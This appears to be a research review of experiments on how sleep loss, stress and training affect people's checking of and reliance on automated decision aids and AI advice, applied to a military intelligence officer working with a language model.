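In the most direct experiment, sleep loss made people more careful. After more than 20 hours awake, students checked an automated aid's diagnoses longer and more fully than when rested, and fewer of them followed the aid when it was wrong. The extra care took effort and slowed their other work. But the experiment covered only one lost night, and the check was a routine people could memorize. In other experiments, tired people relied more on an adviser when they had no evidence to check, and were slow to notice when circumstances changed.

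### A night of fault-finding

Researchers in Berlin trained 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system, which keeps the air in a cabin breathable. When a part failed, an alarm came on and an aid gave a diagnosis. The student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. For half of the students, the aid carried out all the necessary steps once they confirmed its diagnosis. Students could test the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and flow rates, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

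Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after getting up at eight the previous morning. The sessions were a week apart, and half of the students did the night session first. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly in each session. Near the end of the second session, after 36 correct diagnoses in a row, it gave one wrong diagnosis.

| Measure | By day, rested | At night, over 20 hours awake |
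|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness rating, from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Average reaction time in an alertness test | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Share of the readings needed for a full check that students opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Sleepy people also opened more of the readings. Slow reading does not explain that, though it might be enough to explain the extra three seconds.

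The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had opened, on average, 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who caught it had opened all of them. The seven had also checked less as the session went on. Most of their errors therefore seem to come from not looking at the evidence, which more care can cure, rather than from choosing to discount it.

### What the extra care cost

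At night the students rated their effort higher and took longer to click on the icon. This delay grew during the session, even when they had the aid. Similarly, an officer who reads the patrol report twice at 5 a.m. might answer the radio more slowly.

Students whose aid both diagnosed faults and carried out the repairs fixed faults as fast at night as by day. But when the researchers took the aid away for the last 40 minutes, these students were considerably slower at night than by day. Students whose aid only gave a diagnosis worked more slowly at first during the night, but losing the aid did not hurt them more at night than by day. A commander who saw only the first few hours of a night could therefore conclude that the fuller system was the better remedy for fatigue, and learn of its drawback only if it failed towards morning.

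### How much one wrong diagnosis can show

Only 16 students met the wrong diagnosis in each condition, and each met it once. If eight of the 32 would have followed it at any hour, chance alone would split them at least as unevenly as seven to one about one time in 27 (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.04). If one more student had followed the aid at night, the figure would have been about one in nine (p ≈ 0.11), and the difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers reported a smaller p-value, below 0.02, but they used an analysis of variance, which suits averages better than yes-or-no outcomes in small groups. The share of people who would follow such an aid could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 70% by day, and as high as 30% at night.

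The evidence on checking is firmer, because it covers many diagnoses and compares the same 32 people in both conditions. But the order of the sessions weakens it. Everyone who was given the wrong diagnosis by day had used the aid in a night session a week earlier and found it right every time. The published averages imply that students whose day session came first opened about 97% of the needed readings by day, as many as students opened at night. Nearly all the drop in checking came from students who were both rested and in their second session.

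This pattern has two possible explanations. Sleepiness may have stopped people from relaxing as they got used to the aid, or people who had checked it very thoroughly while sleepy may have decided a week later that they didn't need to. A group with two daytime sessions would have helped separate these explanations. If that group had relaxed just as much in its second session, the earlier night session could not have been the cause.

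The conditions also favoured careful work. The researchers had warned everyone to check the aid, an alarm announced every fault, and the other duties were light. A clock showed how long each fault had lasted, but participants had no deadline for answering.

### Why tired people might check more

Earlier work with a similar simulation gave the Berlin researchers some reason to expect less checking. *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments* (Sauer, 1997) describes an experiment in which 16 people ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system after a normal night and after a night without sleep. They used two control panels, one that let them look at any reading whenever they wanted and one on which the computer scheduled their access. Sauer concluded that people coped with sleep loss and the restrictive panel mainly by working harder and changing how they gathered information.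 Few of the secondary tasks suffered, which he took to mean that people had tried to keep up with all their tasks.

In a 1998 journal article that appears to cover the same experiment, the researchers reported that sleep loss did not affect the main task. Operators changed their strategies and did worse on secondary tasks only when they used the panel that restricted access. Together with a later study of simulated night work by Sauer and his colleagues, this suggested that sleepy operators keep up their performance on the main task partly by gathering information in less demanding ways. The operators in Sauer's experiment had to diagnose faults themselves, though, so they had no recommendation to check. The result about access may be more useful to an officer, because a display that lets her open any source report at will could help her more at the end of a night than one that shows her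 the reports in its own order.

The Berlin researchers explain their result with Hockey's compensatory control model. According to this explanation, the students knew they were tired, so they prioritized avoiding wrong repairs and put less effort into less important tasks. The higher effort ratings and slower clicks fit this explanation. The carbon dioxide records fit it less well, because students kept them as punctually at night as by day.

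The researchers also suggest that sleepy people take fewer risks, citing two studies of people who had gone without sleep for up to 36 hours. Other evidence contradicts this. *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making* (Harrison and Horne, 2000) describes a card game in which some packs offered high rewards but lost money in the long run. Rested players learned to avoid those packs, while sleep-deprived players kept choosing them despite heavy losses. In another study covered in the paper, drivers at the end of long shifts were more willing to overtake dangerously. The review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* includes a study in which people who habitually cut their sleep short made riskier decisions than normal sleepers.

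The students may also have opened readings to keep themselves awake, rather than because they were especially suspicious of the aid. If so, a busy operator, such as an officer with a dozen requests open, would have no reason to check more, because the work would already help them stay awake. The Berlin researchers acknowledge that their finding may hold only where workload is fairly low.

All of these explanations except the last require some awareness of being impaired, and the evidence on that is mixed. Harrison and Horne report that people doing a simple vigilance task knew they were getting worse even after 64 hours without sleep. In a test of memory for the order of events, however, sleep-deprived people were more confident than rested people about doubtful answers. In one study they review, people who took 300 mg of modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, overestimated their own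 ability. In another, people on modafinil did not work harder as their sleep loss increased, although the other groups did. An officer given such a drug might therefore become less cautious as well as less sleepy.

Compensating for sleep loss also takes time. Sauer recounts older research in which sleep-deprived people made more errors when they could not control the pace of the task, and so could not slow down to stay accurate. The Berlin students took the extra seconds they wanted, but an officer with three minutes for five reports may have none to spare.

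### Five in the morning without a lost night

The Berlin night session combined a long time awake with the hours before dawn, when the body clock is at its lowest. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested the effect of time of day on its own in a NASA-funded experiment, reported in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. They had 49 people run the same kind of life-support simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping them up all night first. An aid diagnosed the early faults correctly, then gave a wrong diagnosis, and was missing for the last fault.

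People working at 5 a.m. checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, even before anything had gone wrong. They also took more steps to confirm the wrong diagnosis than they had taken with a correct one, while people working at 5 p.m. treated both the same way. The extra checking resembles what the Berlin researchers saw, which suggests that people don't have to be awake all night to show it.

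But the extra steps did not help people make more accurate repairs. Accuracy did not differ detectably between morning and afternoon. On a scale where 1 means every repair order was correct, it was 0.89 with a correct diagnosis, 0.17 with a wrong one and 0.66 with no aid. Clegg and colleagues say the more active monitoring served people well when the aid first failed, but this was true only of how thorough they were. People did far worse with the wrong diagnosis than with no aid, although they handled the unaided fault last, after more practice and after seeing the aid fail.

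Training may explain why extra checks helped the Berlin students but not the participants in the NASA-funded experiment. The students had a four-hour practice session and then passed a 45-minute test. The NASA-funded participants had about an hour on the simulation, including a single practice fault. Someone who does not know how a leaking valve affects the readings gains little by opening more of them. Likewise, an officer who has never learned how rocket crates look from the air would gain little by opening every source report at 5 a.m.

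In a separate session at the opposite time of day, participants worked on four other tasks at once, including watching for a red light. They spotted 85% of the lights at 5 p.m. and 64% at 5 a.m., but the drop appeared only when a simultaneous tracking task was difficult. They rated watching for lights as dull and unimportant. Their pre-dawn caution therefore did not extend to a low-priority signal that nobody pointed out. Similarly, tiredness could make the officer less likely to accept a wrong answer of "rockets" from the model, but more likely to miss something it omitted, such as the mortar position left out of the overnight summary.

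Clegg and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis of studies on sleep disruption. It found that sleep loss impaired performance much less on complex tasks than on simple tests of reaction time and vigilance, and that the impairment was three times as great during the body's night as during its day. An officer who has been awake for 24 hours at 4 a.m. is therefore likely to be more impaired than one who has been awake that long at 4 p.m.

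### Advice with nothing to check it against

An experiment with human advisers found the opposite of the Berlin result. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, asked 96 students to estimate flight distances between European cities. About half had spent the night awake in the laboratory. Each student made an estimate, saw an estimate from one of two advisers, and then gave a final answer. The students believed the advisers were earlier participants, ranked 7th and 52nd out of 100 for accuracy. The better adviser's estimates were off by 16% on average, and the weaker adviser's by 55%.

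The table shows the average weight students gave to the advice, measured as in the pathology experiment, from 0% (ignored) to 100% (adopted).

| Adviser | Rested | One night awake |
|---|---|---|
| ranked 7th | 47% | 53% |
| ranked 52nd | 22% | 34% |
| both together | 34% | 43% |

Sleep-deprived students gave more weight to advice overall, but the increase was clear only for the mediocre adviser. The difference for the good adviser could easily be due to chance. Confusion about which adviser was good probably didn't cause this pattern, because every piece of advice was labelled with the adviser's letter and the students knew the rankings.

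Giving advice more weight was not obviously a mistake. The sleepless students' own first estimates were off by 52%, compared with 46% for rested students, so they had slightly more reason to rely on it. With the good adviser, they ended up as accurate as the rested students, with errors of about 23%. With the mediocre adviser, the extra weight brought no detectable gain.

Some of the increase may also be noise, because erratic second guesses raise this score and tired people are probably more erratic. In 8% of cases, students' second guesses overshot the advice, and the researchers counted these as complete acceptance.

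The two experiments may fit together if tired people doubt themselves. A Berlin student who felt unsure could open the gauges, but a student guessing the distance from Dublin to Helsinki had only the adviser for help. Häusser and colleagues suggest low confidence as one cause, along with weaker self-control, but they measured neither. If doubt is the cause, the officer's behaviour after a night awake will depend on what she can check. With five source reports one click away, she may check more than usual. If the network is down and she has only the model's answer, she may simply take it.

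Even if she has reports to read, she may read them less critically. Harrison and Horne cite research in which sleep-deprived people were less discriminating with ambiguous material and more open to leading remarks. They were also more willing to change their account of an event they had witnessed, particularly after criticism. A summary that begins "tubes consistent with rockets" is a leading remark, and an informant's vague account is ambiguous material. The gauges in the Berlin simulation were neither leading nor ambiguous.

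### Noticing that the aid has changed

Harrison and Horne report that people do well on logical, rule-based tasks after 36 hours or more without sleep, provided that the tasks are interesting, but do badly when they have to deal with surprises, think of something new or revise a strategy. In a marketing game, players who had been awake for 36 hours stuck with decisions that had worked earlier and went bankrupt or nearly so, although they could still understand complicated written material. Similarly, in a study of naval personnel, long sleep loss did not hurt performance in a simulated interception, but 30 hours awake badly hurt performance on a task that required planning ahead and weighing costs against benefits.

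Checking the life-support aid was close to a rule-based task. Each fault had a set of readings that would confirm or rule it out, and the students had learned them. This may be why they could check the aid so well at 5 a.m. It is also some reason to write checking routines as fixed steps, since a tired person can follow "open two source reports" more easily than "be sceptical when something seems odd".

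The officer can't learn from fixed steps that the model has become less reliable since midnight, when the enemy began jamming the drones. She has to notice the change and revise her opinion. Washington State University's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters* describes a simpler test of this ability, in which the university's researchers kept half of a group of 26 adults awake for 62 hours. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each, earning or losing pretend money. They gradually learned which numbers to respond to, and then the researchers reversed the rule without telling them. Rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, but sleep-deprived people had almost no success even after 40.

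Sixty-two hours is much longer than one night, and a choice made in under a second leaves little room for the kind of effort that helped the Berlin students. Other work supports the basic finding, though. The review *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* reports that sleep-deprived people make poorer use of the outcomes of past choices, both in decisions about risk and in tasks that require flexibility. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people used negative feedback less well after as little as eight hours of deprivation.

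A tired operator might catch an aid's first wrong diagnosis and still go back to treating the aid as 98% reliable when its reliability had fallen to 60%. The Berlin experiment could not detect this because the aid failed only once, at the end of the last block in which students had it, so they never had to decide how far to trust it afterwards. Trusting the aid too much does little harm while the operator checks every case. It matters once she has to choose which six of 20 recommendations to check, because that choice depends on how often she thinks the aid is wrong.

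A tired officer may also become less willing to keep checking the aid's advice. Harrison and Horne describe an experiment in which people completed number patterns, a few of which had no solution, though only some participants knew this. After a night without sleep, those who knew spent less time on the task and tried fewer problems, including easy ones, than those who didn't. After normal sleep, knowing made no difference. The researcher concluded that a sense of futility quickly reduces the effort sleepy people make. An officer whose last 200 checks found no errors has good reason to feel that checking is futile, and much more reason than a student who has used an aid for two sessions.

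### Several short nights

Operations more often involve a week of short nights than one night with no sleep. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* suggests that repeated short sleep makes people put less effort into combining feedback over time, while they remain responsive to rewards. This is nearly the reverse of the extra effort seen in Berlin. An officer short of sleep could remember the model's latest success but lose track of its overall record.

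Attention may also get worse from night to night. In *Associations between number of consecutive night shifts and impairment of neurobehavioral performance*, Magee, Sletten and colleagues (2016) tested 34 shift workers on a simulated night shift in the laboratory, just after they had worked between two and seven nights in a row. The more nights they had worked, the larger their lapses in attention at the start and end of the simulated shift. Research of this kind measures alertness, not reliance, so it suggests that the officer will have less attention to give on the sixth night but doesn't show where she will cut back.

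One hint comes from a driving simulator study of 60 people, *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, by Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues. Half had slept less than five hours on average the night before and came in during the evening. In the automated condition, the car drove itself and people only had to supervise it. Half of the tired supervisors looked moderately sleepy within 25 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for tired people who drove by hand. Even well-rested supervisors reached the same level after about 35 minutes, and several people shut their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

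These drivers did not compensate as the Berlin students had. They had no alarm every few minutes, no readings to open and no second task, so nothing prompted them to make an effort. An analyst who watches the model's recommendations scroll past, with authority to object, is in a similar position, while one who has to confirm each recommendation is closer to the Berlin students. Vogelpohl and colleagues suggest, but did not test, regular returns to manual driving as a possible remedy. For the officer, this would mean judging some truck columns without advice.

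Soldiers can't always compensate for sleep loss, even in work they know well. Harrison and Horne describe a simulated operation in which teams worked continuously for up to 80 hours. At around 36 hours they began to lose track of critical tasks, stopped updating their maps with incoming information and put off jobs they had earlier done at once. They were not using a decision aid. None of these experiments shows how soldiers treat automated advice after several short nights, or whether tired people check a language model's answers more or less than rested people do. A model's summary takes more reading than a gauge, so the result from Berlin may not apply to language models.

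Sleep loss also degrades the evidence the officer uses to check the model's advice. In a military-style exercise that Harrison and Horne review, one person had to describe a route by radio to a partner whose map did not show it. Sleep-deprived pairs offered less information unprompted and did worse. If the patrol that saw the trucks has been awake as long as she has, its report may omit the detail that would have revealed the model's mistake, and the model's advice will be based on the same report.

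A short rest may not restore a person's judgment after sleep loss. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then had three hours in bed. They still made more errors than before the sleep loss on tasks that required them to hold back a response. After another night with eight hours in bed, all the measures had returned to normal.

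## Does fear or threat make people follow the machine?

There is little evidence that fear alone makes people accept more of a machine's advice. In the most direct test, military personnel who had just been through a stressful mock interview followed an AI's advice about as often as those who had not. In other experiments, people followed a robot's random advice in a drone-strike game and followed a faulty robot through a smoky building. The experimenters varied the robot but not the threat, so these results can't show how much the threat contributed to people's compliance.

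### A mock interview and two AI partners

McGuire and Bernkopf tested 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Their average age was 32, and 75 were on active duty. About half went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way to stress people in a laboratory. Over 15 minutes, participants prepare a speech, give it to judges as if applying for a job, and do mental arithmetic aloud. The others did a mild version of the same tasks. Anxiety ratings rose only in the stressed group, whose saliva later contained 60% to 80% more cortisol than the other group's.

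Participants then had to learn a pattern in a sequence of numbers and choose whether 1, 2 or 3 came next. They made a choice, saw an AI partner's choice and gave a final answer. One partner, ALEX, was right 90% of the time and the other, SAML, 60%. The researchers told everyone that both were right about 90% of the time, so people had to discover that SAML was worse. Everyone earned 40 cents for each right answer, but only half of the participants knew this.

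Participants practised with each partner for 20 trials while calm, then worked with both after the interview, which is roughly the order a soldier would experience. But 20 trials are not much training, and the gap between practice and use was short.

McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the partner's answer. Participants relied much more on ALEX than on SAML. The researchers had predicted that stress would increase reliance, but it had no statistically significant effect overall, even though stressed participants reported more trust in both partners (p = 0.009).

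This null result doesn't rule out an effect. Pandemic closures left the study short of its planned size, and with about 40 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was fairly large.

### Less difference between a good partner and a bad one

Among the 31 men who did not know about the money, those who had been through the stressful interview relied less on ALEX, the better partner, than those who had not (p = 0.034). Stress made no detectable difference to men who knew about the money. Reliance on SAML stayed between 51% and 60% in all conditions.

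Among stressed men who knew about the money, reliance on ALEX was 27 percentage points higher than on SAML. Among those who did not know, the gap was only 10 points. McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that stress made unmotivated men worse at noticing how well a partner was doing. If these men had become more willing to accept any advice, their reliance on both partners would have risen, but it rose for neither.

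This finding comes from a subgroup and could be due to chance. Testing the effect of stress on men separately for each partner, with and without knowledge of the money, takes four comparisons. If stress had no effect, four independent comparisons would produce at least one result below p = 0.05 about 19% of the time. A combined test of stress, money and partner supported the pattern, but only narrowly (p = 0.043). The researchers had planned to compare men and women, but 17 women were too few for that comparison.

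The men probably got fewer answers right because they relied less on ALEX. Participants disagreed with their partners on 56% of trials. If their errors were unrelated to the partner's and spread evenly over the wrong answers, their own first choices were right about half the time, and ALEX would have been right in about 86% of its disagreements with them. Even SAML would have been right in about half of its disagreements, and the participant in only a third.

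McGuire and Bernkopf treat reliance of 51% to 60% on SAML as well matched to its 60% accuracy, but someone who could not tell which disagreements SAML was getting wrong would have scored higher by switching to its answer every time. Under-reliance was the more common mistake on this task, even with the poor partner.

Money mattered more than stress in this experiment. Stressed participants who knew about the money took longer to reject a partner's answer than to accept it, while those who did not know were about equally quick at both. The researchers interpret the slower rejections as more careful thought. But final decisions took only a little over a second on average, and participants had nothing to look up. The experiment shows how stressed people weigh an adviser's record against their own hunch, but not whether a stressed officer would open the source reports.

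### Decisions to kill with a random adviser

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied higher imagined stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They asked 135 undergraduates and then 423 people online to play a drone operator deciding whether to fire missiles at 12 destinations. To make participants take the game seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

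At each destination, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants chose again, and then they fired or withdrew. The robot agreed with them half the time and disagreed half the time, at random.

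When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. In the first experiment, 72% of initial answers were right, but only 54% of final answers were right when the robot had disagreed.

People did not accept the machine's opinion blindly. The figures from the first experiment imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones (an RSR of 0.47 and a RAIR of 0.72). Their own doubt seems to have guided them, since participants who kept their first answer had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who switched.

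Participants also had little chance to find out that the robot's advice was useless. Nobody told them whether they had been right, and in the first experiment the robot agreed with them on the practice trial. In the second experiment, people rated the robot as more capable of the task than themselves. The robot said at the start that it could make mistakes, but this general warning did not prevent the reversals. A course that tells officers only that a model is fallible gives them a similar warning.

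The odds that participants reversed an identification were about 1.6 times as high for "enemy" as for "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be less open to bad advice to do harm than to bad advice to hold back. The officer might therefore resist a false report of rockets more than a false report of food, which is safer if the false report of rockets does more damage.

Holbrook and colleagues varied the robot but not fear, so their experiments do not show whether fear makes people follow it. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference to how often people reversed their decisions, but a more humanlike manner raised reversals by about three percentage points. The researchers describe the task as not "particularly stressful". They suggest, but did not test, that combat might make people more inclined to treat a machine as a human teammate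 and so to trust it, because fear strengthens the wish for allies and suppressing that inclination takes mental effort.

### A faulty robot in a smoky building

Paul Robinette and his colleagues came closer to real fear in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot to a conference room to fill in a survey, without knowing what the study was about. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

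While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through had exit signs over it.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. Georgia Tech reported that all the volunteers did so, but Robinette gave R&D World (2016) a more exact count for the full 42: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions, and three left by the marked exit. So about 11 of the 16 people outside the main experiment followed it. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

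This result is striking for reliance training because the volunteers had seen the robot fail minutes earlier and still followed it. But the study did not measure the effect of threat, since the researchers varied how the robot had behaved and exposed every volunteer to the smoke. Without a group that chose an exit in a clear hallway, it is unclear whether people followed the robot because they were frightened or because following it was easy.

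In earlier Georgia Tech simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But those simulations differed from the experiment with smoke in other ways. A physical robot in the hallway may be more persuasive than one on a screen, and the volunteers had already followed it once. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) used a virtual maze to study evacuation. They list the riskiness of the situation, the robot's performance and the evacuee's motivation among the factors that researchers need to understand.

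The researchers' explanation was that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. This combines time pressure with danger, and an experiment that used smoke can't separate their effects.

People may follow a robot without trusting it. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) warns that an observer may see trust where a person felt there was no other option. A volunteer who had forgotten the marked doorway would have followed anything that gave a direction. The paper also distinguishes an evacuee, who must choose between a robot's guidance and her own intuition, from an operator, who can take control. The officer is closer to an operator because she can open the reports and overrule the model.

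*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, uses a later design meant to address some of these objections. Participants tour two university buildings in virtual reality with a robot guide. In the first building, the robot tells them that they can go anywhere and use any exit. In the second, it makes two navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks. The robot advises hiding although there are exits nearby, and finally tries to lead people towards a distant exit near the gunman. For a comparison group, it shuts down as soon as the attack begins.

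The comparison group lets the researchers measure how much the bad advice changes people's choices, but not how much the danger does, because everyone faces the gunman. In the calm first building, the researchers record how participants behave and rate the robot, but participants never have to accept or reject the same advice there.

### What stress does to a person's own judgment

Whether a frightened officer should rely on the model depends partly on how much fear impairs her own judgment, and laboratory findings on this conflict. Shields and colleagues found that people made better decisions after stress, while Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) found that they made slightly worse ones (*Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*).

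Doroc and colleagues tested 42 people, mostly students, in the laboratory on two days. On one day the participants gave a mock job speech and did arithmetic in front of two supposed experts. On the other they talked about their hobbies and did easy sums with nobody judging. After each session they solved 72 puzzles. In each puzzle they saw eight items with weights and values, and had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Every puzzle had a right answer, so a change in people's taste for risk could not be mistaken for a change in their judgment.

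Doroc and colleagues focused on the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose. Among them, accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional cortisol rise, against an average of about 80%. Nearly all of this difference came from puzzles where people used the full 40 seconds, on which accuracy was 4.5 points lower. On the other puzzles it was 0.7 points lower, which could easily be chance. The researchers noticed this pattern after the fact, so it needs a new test.

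Stressed people who ran out of time also tended to answer "no", meaning that no combination would work. On puzzles that did have a solution, their accuracy was 25 points lower when time ran out than when it did not, and close to guessing. This could matter for checking AI advice, because an officer who checks a recommendation is also searching for something that may not exist, in her case a fact that contradicts the model. If she finds nothing, she accepts the advice. Fear and a deadline together could therefore make her accept more wrong recommendations, even if she searches hard the whole time. This is a prediction from puzzles that involved no adviser, and nobody has shown it for AI advice.

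The study found little evidence that stress narrows attention. Under stress, people looked at slightly more of the items and, when they ran out of time, looked at each one slightly more briefly. Some of these differences depended on which session came first.

According to Doroc and colleagues' summary of earlier research, researchers increasingly agree that acute stress weakens working memory and flexible thinking, but they also find that it helps people learn from bad outcomes. An officer under stress might therefore be quick to notice that the model has started making mistakes. McGuire and Bernkopf expected stress to increase reliance on SAML, but their stressed participants did not rely on it noticeably more than the calm ones did.

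Some of the disagreement between studies may come from timing. The heart speeds up within seconds of a threat and slows within minutes of its end, while cortisol rises over minutes and stays high for 40 minutes to an hour afterwards. In both the naval experiment and the puzzle experiment, the interview ended before the main task began, so participants made their decisions in the later, hormonal phase. An officer who has to judge the trucks during shelling is in both phases at once.

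### From a mock interview to combat

The table compares what each experiment can show about threat. Only one gave people advice and also compared stressed people with calm ones.

| Experiment | Source of stress | What the experimenters varied | Stressed people compared with calm ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire and Bernkopf | mock interview | stress, the partner's accuracy, knowledge of the money | yes |
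| Holbrook and colleagues, drone strikes | imagined civilian deaths | the robot's body and manner | no |
| *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* | artificial smoke and an alarm | the robot's earlier behaviour | no |
| Holbrook and colleagues, virtual gunman | simulated attack | whether the robot gave advice, and how humanlike it was | no |
| Doroc and colleagues | mock interview | stress | yes, but without advice |

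The drone-strike study of Belgian cadets does not test whether fear makes people follow the machine, because the experimenters varied how much time the cadets had, not how afraid they were.

A mock interview threatens people with embarrassment for 15 minutes, whereas shelling threatens the officer's life and the lives of those around her, and may continue while she decides and long afterwards. The interview also leaves out most of the other conditions that accompany danger in the field. Even the simulated operation that Harrison and Horne describe, which lasted up to 80 hours, tired its teams without putting them in mortal danger. The naval participants played a number game in a laboratory in the afternoon.

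The interview also had nothing to do with the task that followed it. The model's advice may be about the danger the officer is in, because the rockets it reports could be aimed at her headquarters. Fear might then make her focus on the trucks and read every report. Or a warning of "rockets" might alarm her so much that she passes it on at once, since a missed attack could kill her and a false report would kill someone else. An interview about a job can't be used to tell which would happen.

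Real danger could also work partly as an incentive. The naval participants who knew that right answers earned money still clearly distinguished between the two partners under stress, and soldiers in danger have a far stronger reason than 40 cents to get the answer right. But danger may also leave them less able to act on that reason. The naval experiment used only one level of stress, so it can't show at what point this loss of capacity would outweigh the incentive.

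None of these experiments put people in real physical danger while a machine advised them. The virtual gunman experiment comes closest, because Holbrook and colleagues were adding full-body suits that stimulate muscles and nerves so that a simulated injury would hurt. Their paper describes the design but does not report how often people followed the robot. They chose virtual reality partly because a staged emergency has to convince participants without endangering them and satisfy an ethics board.

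Robinson and colleagues threatened participants with electric shocks in a laboratory, but the participants had no adviser. Combat incidents involve real danger and real machines, but researchers cannot safely rerun them with the same operator.

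## Does reliance taught in calm conditions hold up in operations?

Practice with an aid's mistakes makes people check its advice more thoroughly, and in the laboratory the extra checking has lasted through two hours of use. But trainees get better mainly at catching the kind of mistake they practised on, and some people open all the relevant information and still follow wrong advice. There is much less evidence on whether these habits last under stress. The best-known combat incidents don't show whether they do, because in one the crew misread data that was largely correct, and in others the crews had learned in training to trust the system.

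### Practice with missed alarms

Instructors can warn trainees that an aid sometimes fails, or they can let trainees experience a failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches, using the same kind of simulated life-support system as the Berlin experiment on sleep loss. The 24 engineering students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. They began a second session by practicing with the aid.

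The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly during practice for half of the students. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenters told these students after each practice unit how well they had detected the faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

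| Measure in the test | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

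Practice greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second time, the students who had only been warned did almost as well, so one real failure seems to have taught them what the others learned in practice. The advantage of practice was that students saw their first failure where it did no harm. An officer without that practice might first see the aid fail on duty, when an overnight summary leaves out a mortar position.

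The same practice had no detectable effect on commission errors. The aid had already missed two faults during the test before it gave a wrong diagnosis, yet about three-quarters of the students followed that diagnosis, most without checking it fully. The few who caught the error had been more careful from the start, opening 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed the diagnosis. With only 23 students in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the checking figures show no sign of one.

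### Each kind of mistake needs its own practice

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning. But the students who had met wrong diagnoses did not look at the readings any more often while the aid reported no fault. People seem to judge an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, so a failure of one does not make them doubt the other.

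Relying on a system more for one job than for another can be sensible, since it may be good at one and bad at the other. But an officer's course then has to include both wrong answers and omissions. If she has practised only on wrong answers about trucks, she may open the source reports whenever the model's answer is "rockets" and never look for what its summary leaves out.

Practice with wrong diagnoses has a clearer effect on how much people check than on whether they follow a wrong diagnosis. *The Impact of Degree of Automation and System Experience* by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), another paper from the same laboratory, reports that 21% of the students in one such training experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. That is about five of 24 students, too few to show reliably whether practice prevented these errors.

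A further experiment tested 45 people a week after training, a more realistic gap than a few minutes. They had trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation, in which the automation was flawless, missed faults or gave wrong diagnoses, depending on the group. In a three-hour test, people trained with automation that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did. The groups had different levels of trust after training, but those differences disappeared during the test, which is another reason not to judge a course by a trust questionnaire.

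### After 20 correct diagnoses

The officer will go back to a desk where the model is usually right, so what she learns has to last through long runs of good advice. Manzey and colleagues tested this with 88 engineering students, who had two practice sessions and then a third session of work with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid was always correct during practice, although the experimenters warned students to check it. In the third session, half the students got a wrong diagnosis for the first fault, then either five or 20 correct ones in a row, then another wrong one. The other half got their first wrong diagnosis only at that later point.

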